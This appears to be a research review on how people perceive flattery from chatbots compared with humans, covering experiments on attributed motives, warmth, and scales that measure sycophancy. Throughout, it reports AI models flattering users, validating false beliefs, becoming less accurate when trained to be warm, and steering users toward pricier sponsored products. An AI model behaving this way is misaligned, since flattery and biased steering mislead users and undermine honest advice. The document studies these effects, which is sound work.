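Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, had 855 people in the United States read about a used car worth about $30,000. The seller was either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, and the price was either $29,900 or $5,000. Participants decided whether to buy the car and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the seller "is motivated by self-interest".

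Tim, the human seller, averaged 5.28 on perceived self-interest and Salesbot, the robot, averaged 2.77, a very large difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. In some versions the seller thought independently and set the price alone, while in others the manager had to agree to the price. Independence raised perceived self-interest by nearly a point for both sellers. But even the independent robot, at about 3.2, scored well below the man who needed his manager's agreement, at about 4.8. The independent sellers were also more competent in the story, which may explain part of the rise.

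Participants also rated whether the seller had "a hidden agenda in discounting the car", and on this question the man and the robot differed much less. The gap was 0.34 points at $29,900, which was not significant, and 1.12 points at $5,000. At $5,000, the odds that participants would buy the car were 2.25 times as high if the robot was selling it. At $29,900, the seller made no difference.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, studied offers that were better or worse than customers expected. One of their examples is an Uber fare that triples for the return trip from downtown. When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more likely to buy, more satisfied and more willing to use the company again if the offer came from an AI rather than a person. When an offer was better than expected, they reacted more favourably to a person.

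Garvey and colleagues attribute both results to the intentions customers perceived. Customers think a person may act out of selfishness or kindness, but they usually see neither in a machine. They therefore blame a machine less for a bad price and give it less credit for a good one.

Giving the AI a human appearance partly reversed this. Customers saw stronger intentions in a service robot with a human body and face, and responded more favourably to its good offers than to those of a more machine-like AI. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* warns that a human-like AI can also make customers suspicious when it delivers bad news. An experiment described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* also found a drawback to human likeness. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or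 act selfishly, against an AI agent. They cooperated less and less with a human-like agent, but their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady.

### What these results predict for praise

A compliment is usually welcome, as a good offer is, so the bakery owner should give the chatbot less credit for its praise than she gives the employee, because she doesn't think the chatbot meant to be kind. If she later decides that the praise was flattery, she can blame the employee for selfishness but has less reason to blame the chatbot, so her opinion of the employee, which may have started higher, could also fall further.

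The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on generous offers. In Garvey and colleagues' experiments, customers reacted better when a good offer came from a person, while in Lebrun and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to buy the $5,000 car from a robot. Both results make sense if the offers in Garvey and colleagues' experiments seemed kind and the $5,000 car seemed too good to be true.

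Praise may work in a similar way. If the employee calls the plan promising, the owner may value that more than the same word from a chatbot. But if he calls her the most gifted baker in the country, she may wonder what he wants. From a chatbot, she may dismiss the same sentence as the way such programs write. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants placed more moral trust in the human adviser, which fits the prediction about mild praise, since the affirming replies were formal and fairly restrained.

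The comparison with discounts is weak because a dealer needs a reason to give up $25,000, while someone who gives a compliment loses no money. Praise from a person may therefore have to be quite extravagant before people look for a motive.

### Blame for biased hiring

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) studied the link between motive and blame in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the initial screener of applications gave women lower scores. The screener was either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm.

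The main experiment analyzed responses from 770 people, who rated statements about the screener, such as "dislikes women" or "is prejudiced", from 0 to 100. Perceived prejudice averaged 75 for the specialist and 59 for the algorithm, and moral outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. After Bigman and colleagues accounted for the difference in perceived prejudice, the difference in outrage was no longer significant.

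The difference in outrage was not significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited more. Adding people after seeing a result raises the risk of a false positive, but the difference in the full sample was still significant after a correction for this. Five other experiments also found less outrage at an algorithm. The difference ranged from 0.26 standard deviations among 1,503 people in the UK to 0.80 in a sample of 122.

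People saw less prejudice in the algorithm but still saw some, since its rating of 59 is above the middle of the scale. Some may have been describing its results rather than its feelings. People who call a chatbot "sycophantic" could likewise be describing either its output or its feelings.

People also gave less credit for good results when an algorithm was responsible. In another experiment, 211 people rated companies that either discriminated against women or hired more of them than almost any competitor. A company that did well on equality scored 51 for praise and reward when a person was responsible, and 42 when an algorithm was. This matches the weaker response to good offers from an AI.

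These results don't prove that seeing a motive causes the outrage, because anger may have led participants to judge the screener more prejudiced. Bigman and colleagues therefore tried to change the perceived motive. In one experiment, 783 people read about discrimination by a person or by an algorithm, and some also learned about the company that had programmed the algorithm. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

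| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Moral outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm whose makers treat women badly | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing said about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm whose makers treat women well | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Learning that the algorithm's makers were sexist led participants to see it as just as prejudiced as the person. If flattery works similarly, a chatbot could seem as self-interested as the employee once the owner learns what its maker gains from her visits. However, participants may simply have disliked the sexist company and judged everything connected with it more harshly.

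The other experiment avoided that problem by not mentioning the makers. It described the same algorithm to 737 people either as forming tastes and opinions like a human or as a tool that calculates. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that the description also reduced outrage in another way, which cancelled out the effect of the perceived prejudice. A simpler explanation is that people do not always condemn a machine more when they attribute more of a motive to it. The owner might likewise think that a chatbot wants to please her without liking it any less.

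*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) contradicts the basic finding. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. The paper is a conference abstract, so it carries less weight than the longer series of experiments, but it shows that the direction of the difference is not settled.

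People's judgments of AI may depend on what they compare it with. In research described in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, people judged how likely they were to face discrimination from AI systems and from human recruiters. AI seemed less problematic to those who considered human recruiters first. People might similarly find a chatbot refreshingly honest after dealing with a flattering colleague, or suspect it sooner than a colleague after reading about sycophantic chatbots.

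### Intentions and consciousness in chatbots

People may see more of a mind in a chatbot than in a program that scores job applications, because a chatbot holds a conversation. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming found that most participants in the United States attributed at least some conscious experience to large language models, and those more familiar with AI attributed more.

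"At least some" includes people who think a model has only a trace of experience. Believing that a model is conscious is also different from believing that it has a motive. The owner could believe that a chatbot feels something when it reads her plan without believing that it wants anything from her.

Familiarity had a different effect in one of the hiring experiments. Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI tended to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and their reactions to a person and to an algorithm differed more. People may see a system as more mechanical if they know how it works, but as more alive if they talk to it every day. The two results could also differ because one concerned outrage and the other consciousness.

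*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. They do so most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they say.

This way of speaking can be useful. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that you can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs, goals and intentions. When the bakery owner says "it just wants to please me", she may only be predicting that it will praise her next plan too. That prediction could protect her as well as a belief in a real motive would, because she would know that the praise does not depend on the plan.

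When researchers ask people whether a chatbot "intends" to please its users, the yes answers will include both people who believe it has that intention and people who use the word as shorthand. Asking what the chatbot would gain from pleasing users, or whether it deserves blame, would help to separate the two groups.

Flattery may make a chatbot seem more conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which how conscious a model seemed to people depended more on whether its dialogue expressed emotion and reflected on itself than on how much it seemed to know. A reply such as "I love this idea" expresses emotion, so it might lead a user to think that the chatbot means its praise. But the same cue made a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

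### The company behind the chatbot

Even if a chatbot has no motives, the company that runs it may profit when users enjoy being flattered. The philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits argue that the economics of AI platforms favour sycophancy. *When the market asks no price* (Niculescu, 2026) lists the three pressures they identify: measures of user engagement, data collection and the wish to avoid liability. The bakery owner, for example, gives the company more data about herself each time she returns.

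Cheng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experiments, warning that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, recount how OpenAI replaced an agreeable model in the summer of 2025. Many subscribers had grown attached to its warm tone and complained, and the company restored access to it.

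A company's interests can also shape a chatbot's advice more directly. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* describes a University of Washington and Princeton University study of how models behave when advertising is involved. In most cases the models steered users towards more expensive sponsored products, even when an identical product cost half as much. The study concerned selling rather than flattery, but it shows that a chatbot can serve someone else's interests even if it has no wishes of its own.

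The incentive to flatter varies. A company that sells a model to programmers will lose customers if the model approves code that doesn't work. A business owner whose plan a model praises may not discover for a year that the plan was bad, so she has less chance to punish the company for misplaced praise.

The car experiment offers some indirect evidence on whether users think about these interests, because participants also rated whether the dealership's manager had a hidden agenda. When the car cost $5,000, they suspected the robot's manager less than the man's, by 0.46 points. If people who trust a machine suspect its operators instead, they should have suspected the robot's manager more.

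Participants did not ignore the manager, though, since lowering the price to $5,000 raised suspicion of him by 0.51 points and of the robot by 0.56. Using a robot seems to have reduced suspicion of the dealership as a whole rather than shifting it from the seller to the manager. The effect could be stronger with a chatbot, because the story named the manager and described what he did, while a chatbot's user sees nobody behind the program.

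Companies do not always escape blame by using a machine. In another of the hiring experiments, 458 people rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned of the discrimination. Beforehand, they were more outraged at a company that screened applications with an algorithm than at one that used a person (24 against 11 out of 100). Afterwards the ratings were 65 and 60, not a significant difference. People may hold a company responsible for choosing to use a machine even when they see less motive in the machine.

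Some users notice that chatbots flatter. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and, according to Niculescu, documented the informal methods people use to detect it. But a user can detect flattery without attributing it to a company's wish for profit. Researchers could measure how many users make that connection by asking them why a chatbot praised them and counting how many mention the company unprompted.

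### Incentives without intentions

A company can profit from flattery that nobody there intended. Suppose its staff test two versions of a chatbot and release the one whose users return more often. If people prefer the more agreeable version, they will release that one, and after many such choices the chatbot could become very flattering without anyone deciding that it should. Niculescu compares the result to manipulation but stresses that it does not require intent.

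The staff may also know about the flattery and leave it alone. Psychiatric Times' *Why Do Chatbots Make So Many Mistakes* says that programmers are often unaware of the harmful consequences of their decisions or indifferent to them. A company that has not noticed the flattery is not planning to manipulate anyone, but one that knowingly keeps it because users return is closer to the store that printed the flattering leaflet. A company can also decide that its model flatters too much, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its April 2025 update, whether out of concern for users or for its own reputation.

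Intention affects how much the owner should blame the company, but not how much she should discount the praise. A process that favours agreeable replies would lead the chatbot to praise her plan whether or not it was good.

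## Experiments and surveys on chatbots that seem human

Some chatbots write like a close friend and others like a reference book. If people judge flattery by the kind of mind they attribute to the flatterer, a friendlier style should change how they take the same praise, but it isn't obvious whether they would take it better or worse.

The bakery owner might come to think of her chatbot as a kind of person. If she believes it has intentions, she can ask what it wants from her, and its praise may start to seem as calculated as the employee's. If she believes it has feelings, she can believe that it admires her plan, and the praise will seem sincere. Someone who anthropomorphises a chatbot probably does some of both, so the two effects could cancel out. A study that measured only how human the chatbot seemed would then find no change in how people judged its praise.

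How a chatbot talks is also different from what people conclude about its mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* makes this distinction for robots in its title. For example, a company can add "Hey there" to every reply without convincing users that the program has intentions or feelings.

Few studies separately measure how much agency and how much experience people attribute to a chatbot, and those that do are not about flattery. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* distinguishes cognitive from affective anthropomorphism of voice assistants, and argues that both can give users a sense of social connection. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people answered general knowledge questions with a chatbot's help. How intelligent they thought the chatbot was predicted changes in their beliefs better than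 how conscious they thought it was. This suggests that attributed agency matters more for influence than attributed experience. The evidence is weak, though, because a user can think a chatbot is intelligent without thinking it wants anything. Dohnány and colleagues conclude that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more susceptible to a chatbot.

Two experiments have varied both how much a chatbot agreed with people and how friendly it sounded. Neither separately measured how much people thought the chatbot could plan and act (agency) and how much they thought it could feel (experience).

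### The same verdict in two styles

Cheng and colleagues ran another experiment with 804 people, using the same four Reddit disputes as in their experiment on source labels. This time, all participants knew that an AI had written the reply. Some read a neutral version, and others read one that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound casual and personal, like a close friend. In the pregnancy dispute, the neutral affirming reply began "You're not in the wrong", and the friendly one began "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong". The friendly critical reply ended with encouragement and a heart emoji.

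The table shows how much the affirming reply changed each answer, compared with the critical reply in the same style. The values in the friendly column are sums of coefficients from the regression table in Cheng and colleagues' preprint.

| Outcome | Neutral style | Friendly style |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
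| Likelihood of using this AI again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | −0.02 |

The affirming reply influenced people about equally in both styles. For how strongly people felt they were in the right, the 95% interval for the difference between the styles runs from −0.51 to +0.38, so a friendly style could have weakened the effect by about a quarter or strengthened it by just under a fifth. The result for willingness to repair is less precise, and the friendly style could have made that effect almost 50% stronger.

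Opinions of the AI followed a different pattern. In the neutral style, people placed more moral trust in an AI that took their side than in one that criticised them. In the friendly style, they trusted both about equally, mostly because friendliness raised moral trust in the critical AI by 0.41 points. It lowered trust in the affirming AI by about 0.22 points, within the margin of error. Participants may therefore have given extra credit to a friendly AI that told them they were wrong, but they did not clearly lose trust in a friendly AI that flattered them.

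The evidence for this pattern is weak. The 0.41-point rise, or 0.39 after adjusting for differences between the disputes, was statistically significant in the preprint. In the journal article, which corrects for the number of outcomes tested, style has no significant main effect on any measure, and only its interaction with sycophancy on moral trust remains significant. The article gives that interaction as −0.57, but the preprint gives the same number and interval for the likelihood of using the AI again, and −0.63 for moral trust. One of the two probably contains a copying error.

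The two styles were also less different than their names suggest. The neutral reply was hardly machine-like, since it described the poster's wish to share his news as "understandable". Both replies described him as thoughtful, but the friendly one contained more praise, adding that his behaviour "shows a lot of empathy on your part". A reader who trusted the friendly reply less could have been reacting to the extra compliment rather than to the human-like tone.

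### Agreement with and without compliments

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) separated agreement from praise more deliberately. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot first gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. One version then gave only arguments that supported that opinion, while another kept presenting both sides. Both versions came in a complimentary form, which used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and a neutral form.

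Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Manner | Adapts to the user's view | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic when it agreed with people, while the neutral one seemed more authentic when it agreed. This interaction was significant (p = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Sun and Wang describe the half-point drop in the complimentary version as significant too, but judging by the published standard errors, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in eleven, and the gap in the neutral version about one time in five. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a chatbot's manner changes how people take its agreement, but it does not establish the drop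 or the rise separately.

The authenticity scale comes closer to measuring motive than the moral trust scale in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because one of its three items asked whether the chatbot "is pretending something just to please its users". The other two asked whether the replies felt artificial and whether they seemed insincere, and Sun and Wang report only the combined score. A low rating could therefore come from a participant who thought the chatbot was trying to please users or from one who thought it sounded like a machine. Sounding like a machine might explain why the neutral chatbot seemed less authentic when it presented both sides, since a program that answers every opinion with pros and cons can sound scripted.

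In written comments, participants complained about both the apparent motives and the usefulness of the complimentary chatbot that agreed with everything. Twenty-six people were sceptical of it, and some found it disingenuous or manipulative. One compared it to a human "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, and so judged it by a standard learned from people. Ten complained that it added little to their arguments, an opinion they could have reached without thinking about motives.

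Users could more easily mistake the neutral chatbot's agreement for an assessment of their arguments. One user, a 26-year-old man, wrote that he didn't think it agreed because of its programming, and that he had been making good points. The bakery owner could reason the same way, because if the chatbot doesn't praise her effusively, she has one less sign that it would have approved of any plan.

When the chatbot adapted to participants' views, they felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws, whether or not it also complimented them. These reactions were associated with higher trust in its competence. Agreement could make a chatbot pleasant to deal with even though compliments made it seem fake.

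Attitudes towards self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who started with a definite view, 72.9% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 67.9% after talking to the complimentary one. Each of the four groups had about 56 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the terms changed

The first version of Sun and Wang's paper called the two factors "sycophancy" and "friendliness". By those definitions, a chatbot that praised users heavily but kept a balanced view would be friendly but not sycophantic. The latest version divides sycophancy into two parts, stance adaptation and conversational demeanor. Both versions report the same number of participants and pretest results, so they appear to describe one experiment.

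The paper's first and latest versions describe the chatbots' instructions differently. In the first, the neutral chatbot that agreed with people was told to compliment what they said. In the latest, the neutral chatbots were told to avoid praise. If the earlier wording is accurate, that chatbot may have complimented people too, just without enthusiasm. Participants' ratings suggest that the contrast was slight, since they gave the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for being warm, polite and complimentary, and the neutral ones 4.81.

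Despite these problems, both experiments found that agreeing with people helped a chatbot's reputation less when it also sounded warm. We would expect this if a human-like manner makes a motive easier to imagine, as it did for the human-like robot in Garvey and colleagues' research on price offers. But it could also happen without people thinking about the chatbot's mind. Warmth and agreement are both ways of pleasing someone, and two signs of the same tendency are easier to notice than one. Readers would also be more suspicious of a supermarket leaflet that flattered them on every line than of one that did so once, without thinking that the leaflet had feelings.

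Neither experiment suggests that a warmer manner makes flattery more influential. Lee also found no such effect in an experiment with cartoon characters, though the computer in that experiment was far simpler.

### People who readily see chatbots as human

Folk and colleagues compared people rather than chatbots, and found a correlation between anthropomorphism and feeling connected to AI companions. This correlation doesn't show that people who anthropomorphise readily also take a chatbot's flattery more as they would a person's.

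Feeling connected to a chatbot could itself lead people to see it as more human. For example, a user who has confided in it for months may start to talk about its moods. Loneliness could also produce both the feeling of connection and the impression that the chatbot is human-like. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* describes research in which people who felt disconnected from others saw more thoughtfulness and sympathy in pets. People also reported more belief in agents such as God or angels when researchers made them feel lonely, and reminding people of their social ties could reduce anthropomorphism. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* links seeing AI as human-like with a stronger wish to belong. A lonely user might welcome a chatbot's praise because she is lonely, whatever she thinks about its mind.

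Feeling connected to a chatbot is also different from judging its flattery. Suppose people who anthropomorphise a chatbot only a little trust it at 3 out of 7 when it is frank and 4 when it flatters, while people who anthropomorphise it a lot trust it at 4 and 5. The second group trusts the chatbot more in both cases, but flattery adds one point in each group, so anthropomorphism has not changed how people respond to it. Detecting such a change requires comparing a flattering chatbot with a frank one.

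Cheng and colleagues' experiments show how uncertain such comparisons between people can be. In the experiment with two styles, the affirming reply affected people's sense of being right more if they had more positive attitudes towards AI. In the live chat about participants' own quarrels, this difference was not significant. A study of anthropomorphism and flattery would face the same problem, although anthropomorphising AI is different from liking it.

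A better test would randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same chatbot. One description could say that it makes plans and pursues goals, another that it feels pleasure and disappointment, a third that it does both and a fourth that it does neither. Bigman and colleagues used a description of this kind to change how prejudiced a hiring algorithm seemed. If people suspect a motive when they think a chatbot has intentions, describing its plans and goals should make its flattery seem more self-interested. Its praise should seem more sincere when it is described as having feelings, if people take feelings as a sign that praise is meant.

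### Feeling cared for by a program

People's responses to chatbots also conflict with the idea that praise must seem sincere to please. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compare chatbots with what psychologists know about close relationships. They cite ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed. Its users said they felt it truly understood them, and asked for time alone with it. People also become attached to celebrities and fictional characters, who cannot return the feeling, and chatbots have the advantage of being able to reply.

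In one survey of 145 users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, 88% called it their "partner". Smith and colleagues caution that most such studies rely on small samples or on people who already use these products, so the studies provide little evidence about the wider population.

Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence that the feeling persists when people know its source, since none of their warning banners made people feel less understood or cared for. But people can know that a chatbot is a program without believing that it can't care, as Colombatto and Fleming's survey on consciousness suggests. To show that people can feel cared for by a chatbot they believe can't care, researchers would need to ask the same users about both the feeling and the belief. They would also need to word the questions carefully. Sun and Wang asked participants whether the chatbot "would respond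 caringly" if they shared their concerns, and a person could agree while thinking that it only acts as if it cares.

If the bakery owner can feel cared for without believing that anyone cares, the thought that nobody means the praise may spoil her pleasure less than one would expect. She might find the praise hollow when she thinks about it but enjoy it the rest of the time.

Smith and colleagues also point out that a chatbot has no tangible needs for its user to attend to. She can't make sacrifices for it as she would for a friend, so the relationship is one-sided. The chatbot's lack of needs also gives her a reason to think that it has nothing to gain from flattering her. Praise from an employee can seem both warmer and more suspect because he has a life of his own in which her opinion matters.

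A chatbot's caring manner can serve the needs of the company behind it. Replika's website advertises "the AI companion who cares". Microsoft judges XiaoIce, its companion chatbot, partly by the average number of exchanges per conversation, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. A user who knew this might see warmth as a sales technique. But Dohnány and colleagues argue that people who form trusting, emotionally dependent relationships with a chatbot may struggle to tell when its replies deserve scepticism. If they are right, these users are the least likely to think about the company's interests, even though they have the most reason to.

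### Warmer chatbots say different things

Researchers can change a chatbot's tone in the laboratory while keeping its message nearly the same, but outside the laboratory the two tend to change together. In a study published in *Nature*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) retrained five AI models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. The researchers defined warmth partly by whether a model's replies lead users to infer positive intent, so the training aimed to create an impression that could make flattery seem sincere.

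The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives the rules for making replies warmer. The new replies had to include empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, with all factual details unchanged. No rule called for more agreement on matters of fact, yet the trained models became less accurate when they wrote their own replies. Perhaps they learned to avoid disappointing people, since human friends who are being gentle also tend to soften the facts.

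Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of finished replies, so the friendly adviser gave the same verdict as the neutral one. That is the right way to test whether tone alone matters, but it doesn't show how people fare with a model trained to be warm. Such a model could agree with people more often, and mislead them more for that reason alone.

The same confound affects surveys. If users of a warm companion chatbot rate it as more sycophantic than users of a plain assistant rate theirs, they may be suspicious of its human-like manner or may have correctly noticed that it agrees with them more. If they rate it as less sycophantic, its warmth may be keeping them from noticing how often it agrees with them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure how often each chatbot wrongly agrees, as well as survey its users.

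A chatbot's warm manner can give the bakery owner reason to discount its praise, even if she sees no motive behind it. Suppose a plain chatbot approves every good business plan and half of the bad ones. If she starts out thinking her plan has a 50% chance of being good, the chatbot's approval should raise her confidence to 67%. If warmth training made the chatbot 40% more likely to approve a bad plan, it would approve 70% of bad plans, and its approval should raise her confidence to only 59%.

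## Ratings and user accounts of flattering chatbots

Few experiments have measured how sycophantic people find a speaker. The studies of source labels, for example, measured trust and changes of mind but not perceived sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Social Sycophancy Scale, to measure it in three studies with 877 people.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Rehani and colleagues listed nine facets that sycophancy might have and wrote 30 statements to cover them. Participants read a conversation between a user and a language model, then rated their agreement with each statement about the model from 1 to 5. In the first study, 291 people read conversations about stress with chatbots that had different instructions about empathy. In the second study (291 people) and the third (295), some chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the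 user's view.

The final scale has eight statements in three factors, which are groups of statements that people tend to rate alike. The table gives the average scores and the correlations with trust, listing the second study's figure before the third's. A is the user and B is the chatbot.

| Factor | Statements | Flattering chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
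| Uncritical agreement | Supported A's viewpoint; disagreed with A's points (reversed); questioned A's assumptions (reversed) | 4.46, 4.20 | 2.70, 3.01 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery; appeared eager to please A; prioritized getting in A's good graces | 3.82, 3.64 | 2.17, 2.37 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; appeared excited to engage with A | 3.93, 4.01 | 3.51, 3.61 | 0.24, 0.25 |
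| All eight statements | | 4.09, 3.94 | 2.70, 2.92 | −0.08, −0.11 |

Participants easily told the two kinds of chatbot apart. The chatbots' overall scores differed by 2.3 standard deviations in the second study and 1.6 in the third. Excitement contributed least to the difference, because even the challenging chatbots seemed fairly enthusiastic.

People who found B obsequious tended to trust it less, and people who found it excited tended to trust it more. These tendencies largely cancel out in the overall sycophancy score, which is almost unrelated to trust. A speaker could score as very sycophantic and lose little trust, as long as it seemed excited rather than obsequious. But the same reader rated both sycophancy and trust, so the correlations can't show which caused the other. Someone who already distrusts chatbots may see flattery in a remark that another reader takes as kindness.

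A speaker can also get a high score without flattering anyone. Suppose the bakery owner's plan is good, and an honest friend fully supports it and is excited to talk about it, without flattering her. Readers might give the friend 5 for agreement, 1 for obsequiousness and 5 for excitement, which averages 3.5 over the eight statements, well above the challenging chatbots' 2.70 and 2.92. Only the statement about excessive flattery concerns whether the speaker went too far.

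Rehani and colleagues also had three language models rate 838 conversations on the scale. The models gave the flattering chatbots average scores between 4.73 and 4.91, compared with about 4 from human readers. They gave the challenging chatbots between 2.34 and 2.77, mostly below the human averages of 2.70 and 2.92. Automated ratings may be good enough to rank chatbots, but they exaggerate the difference people see between flattering and challenging ones.

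### What the scale can say about motive

Rehani and colleagues consulted five dictionaries, all of which mention self-gain, but did not include it in their nine starting facets. These were agreement, disagreement, uncritical evaluation, deference to authority, hedging, inauthenticity, obsequiousness, over-affiliation and excitement. They therefore did not design the questionnaire to measure whether the speaker had anything to gain.

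Insincerity, another theme in the dictionaries, did make the list as inauthenticity. Rehani and colleagues dropped the statements about sincerity and naturalness after the first study because they caused errors in the reliability analysis and had no consistent relation to the other statements. Dropping them for statistical reasons doesn't show that sincerity is irrelevant to sycophancy. The first study's chatbots differed in empathy rather than flattery, so that study was a poor test of whether flattery seems insincere. Readers may also have disagreed about what it means for a chatbot to be sincere. One might call its praise insincere because no program means what it writes, and another might call it sincere because a program has no reason to lie.

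Of the eight remaining statements, "prioritized getting in A's good graces" comes closest to a motive. It describes the speaker's aim but not the reason for it. An employee may want to be in his boss's good graces because he hopes for a promotion, or only because he likes being liked. "Appeared eager to please A" suggests a wish, which is closer to attributed experience than to attributed agency.

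Participants were at least as ready to describe the chatbots as wanting to please as to say that the chatbots flattered too much. Their average ratings across flattering and challenging chatbots were 3.01 in the second study and 3.20 in the third for "good graces", and 3.22 and 3.19 for "eager to please". "Showed excessive flattery", which only describes behaviour, averaged 2.74 and 2.64. Participants may have meant the first two descriptions loosely, though, as someone might say that a shop's website is eager to sell.

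These ratings are hard to interpret without knowing who participants thought was speaking. Rehani and colleagues called the model "Responder" in the first study and "B" in the other two. They describe it as "ambiguously labelled" and don't report whether participants knew it was an AI. Many probably guessed from its style. Others may have imagined a friend or a counsellor, and could then have meant "eager to please" literally. If both groups were large, the averages combine judgements of a supposed person and a supposed machine. Asking participants afterwards what they took B to be would have separated the two groups.

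### Comparing a person's score with a chatbot's

Rehani and colleagues tested the scale only on language models, and people may read its statements differently when the speaker is human. It would therefore be premature to use the scale to compare average ratings between one group that reads praise from "a person" and another that reads the same praise from "an AI".

Suppose readers find the bakery employee and the chatbot equally excessive but hesitate to say that a program wants to get into anyone's good graces. They might give the employee 4 and the chatbot 3 on that statement, and rate the two the same on everything else. The employee would then score 0.33 points higher for obsequiousness and 0.125 points higher overall. A researcher who looked only at the averages might report that people find human flattery slightly more excessive, although readers rated the two differently only on motive.

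Psychologists check for this problem by testing measurement invariance, that is, whether the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. They check that the statements form the same factors, that each statement is tied to its factor equally strongly in both groups, and that two speakers who seem equally sycophantic get the same rating on each statement. All three must hold for a fair comparison of averages. If only the statements about pleasing A worked differently for the two sources, that would suggest that people see different aims behind the same words.

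### How much praise is too much

Rehani and colleagues compared chatbots that flattered with chatbots that challenged, so they could not locate the point at which support becomes off-putting. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used five kinds of reply:

- a critical reply that questioned the user's view
- a neutral one that took no side
- an affirmative one that gave polite, limited support
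- a sycophantic one that praised the user and took the user's side
- a hyper-sycophantic one that glorified the user's view

The 1,003 participants read a series of scenarios, each with one AI reply, and rated the AI's sycophancy, trustworthiness, competence and warmth from 1 to 7. About half read about conflicts at work and the rest about personal conflicts.

The AI seemed more sycophantic as its replies became more approving, with an especially large rise between the affirmative and the sycophantic reply. But trust and perceived competence rose from the critical reply to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell when the reply became sycophantic. Perceived warmth was usually highest for the affirmative reply.

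In personal relationship conflicts, however, the AI seemed warmer again when it glorified the user's view. Yu and Rau suggest that readers took this as emotional support from an outsider. Trust and perceived competence fell most visibly in work scenarios and in disagreements about tasks. A business owner might therefore trust a chatbot less if it lavishly praised her plan, but find it kind if it supported her just as lavishly in a quarrel with her sister.

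The turning point depends partly on how Yu and Rau made the replies. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, definitions of the five levels and told it to write replies that differed in how sycophantic they seemed. Opinions of the AI began to fall at roughly the level where they first instructed the model to be sycophantic. The results show that people recognise and dislike what the researchers defined as excess, but a designer can't work out from them how many compliments are too many.

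Yu and Rau's questionnaire includes one statement about the AI's motive, that it "seemed to be siding with me just to please me", and one about its behaviour, that it would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong. Participants' ratings of these and the other four statements were so closely correlated that one factor accounted for 72% of the variation. Participants who thought the AI was trying to please them also tended to think that it would have approved of anything.

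People might hold one of these beliefs without the other more often if the speaker were human. An investor who puts her own money into the bakery has an obvious interest, but she has good reason not to praise a bad plan. People have less experience of chatbots with an interest in being right, so "it wants to please me" and "it agrees with everyone" may be the same complaint.

### Ratings from people who were flattered themselves

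Participants in Rehani and colleagues' study read somebody else's conversation, and those in Yu and Rau's study imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict. When a person flatters someone, the target is usually less suspicious than an observer. In several experiments, people rated a chatbot that agreed with their own views, and most of these experiments found little sign of suspicion.

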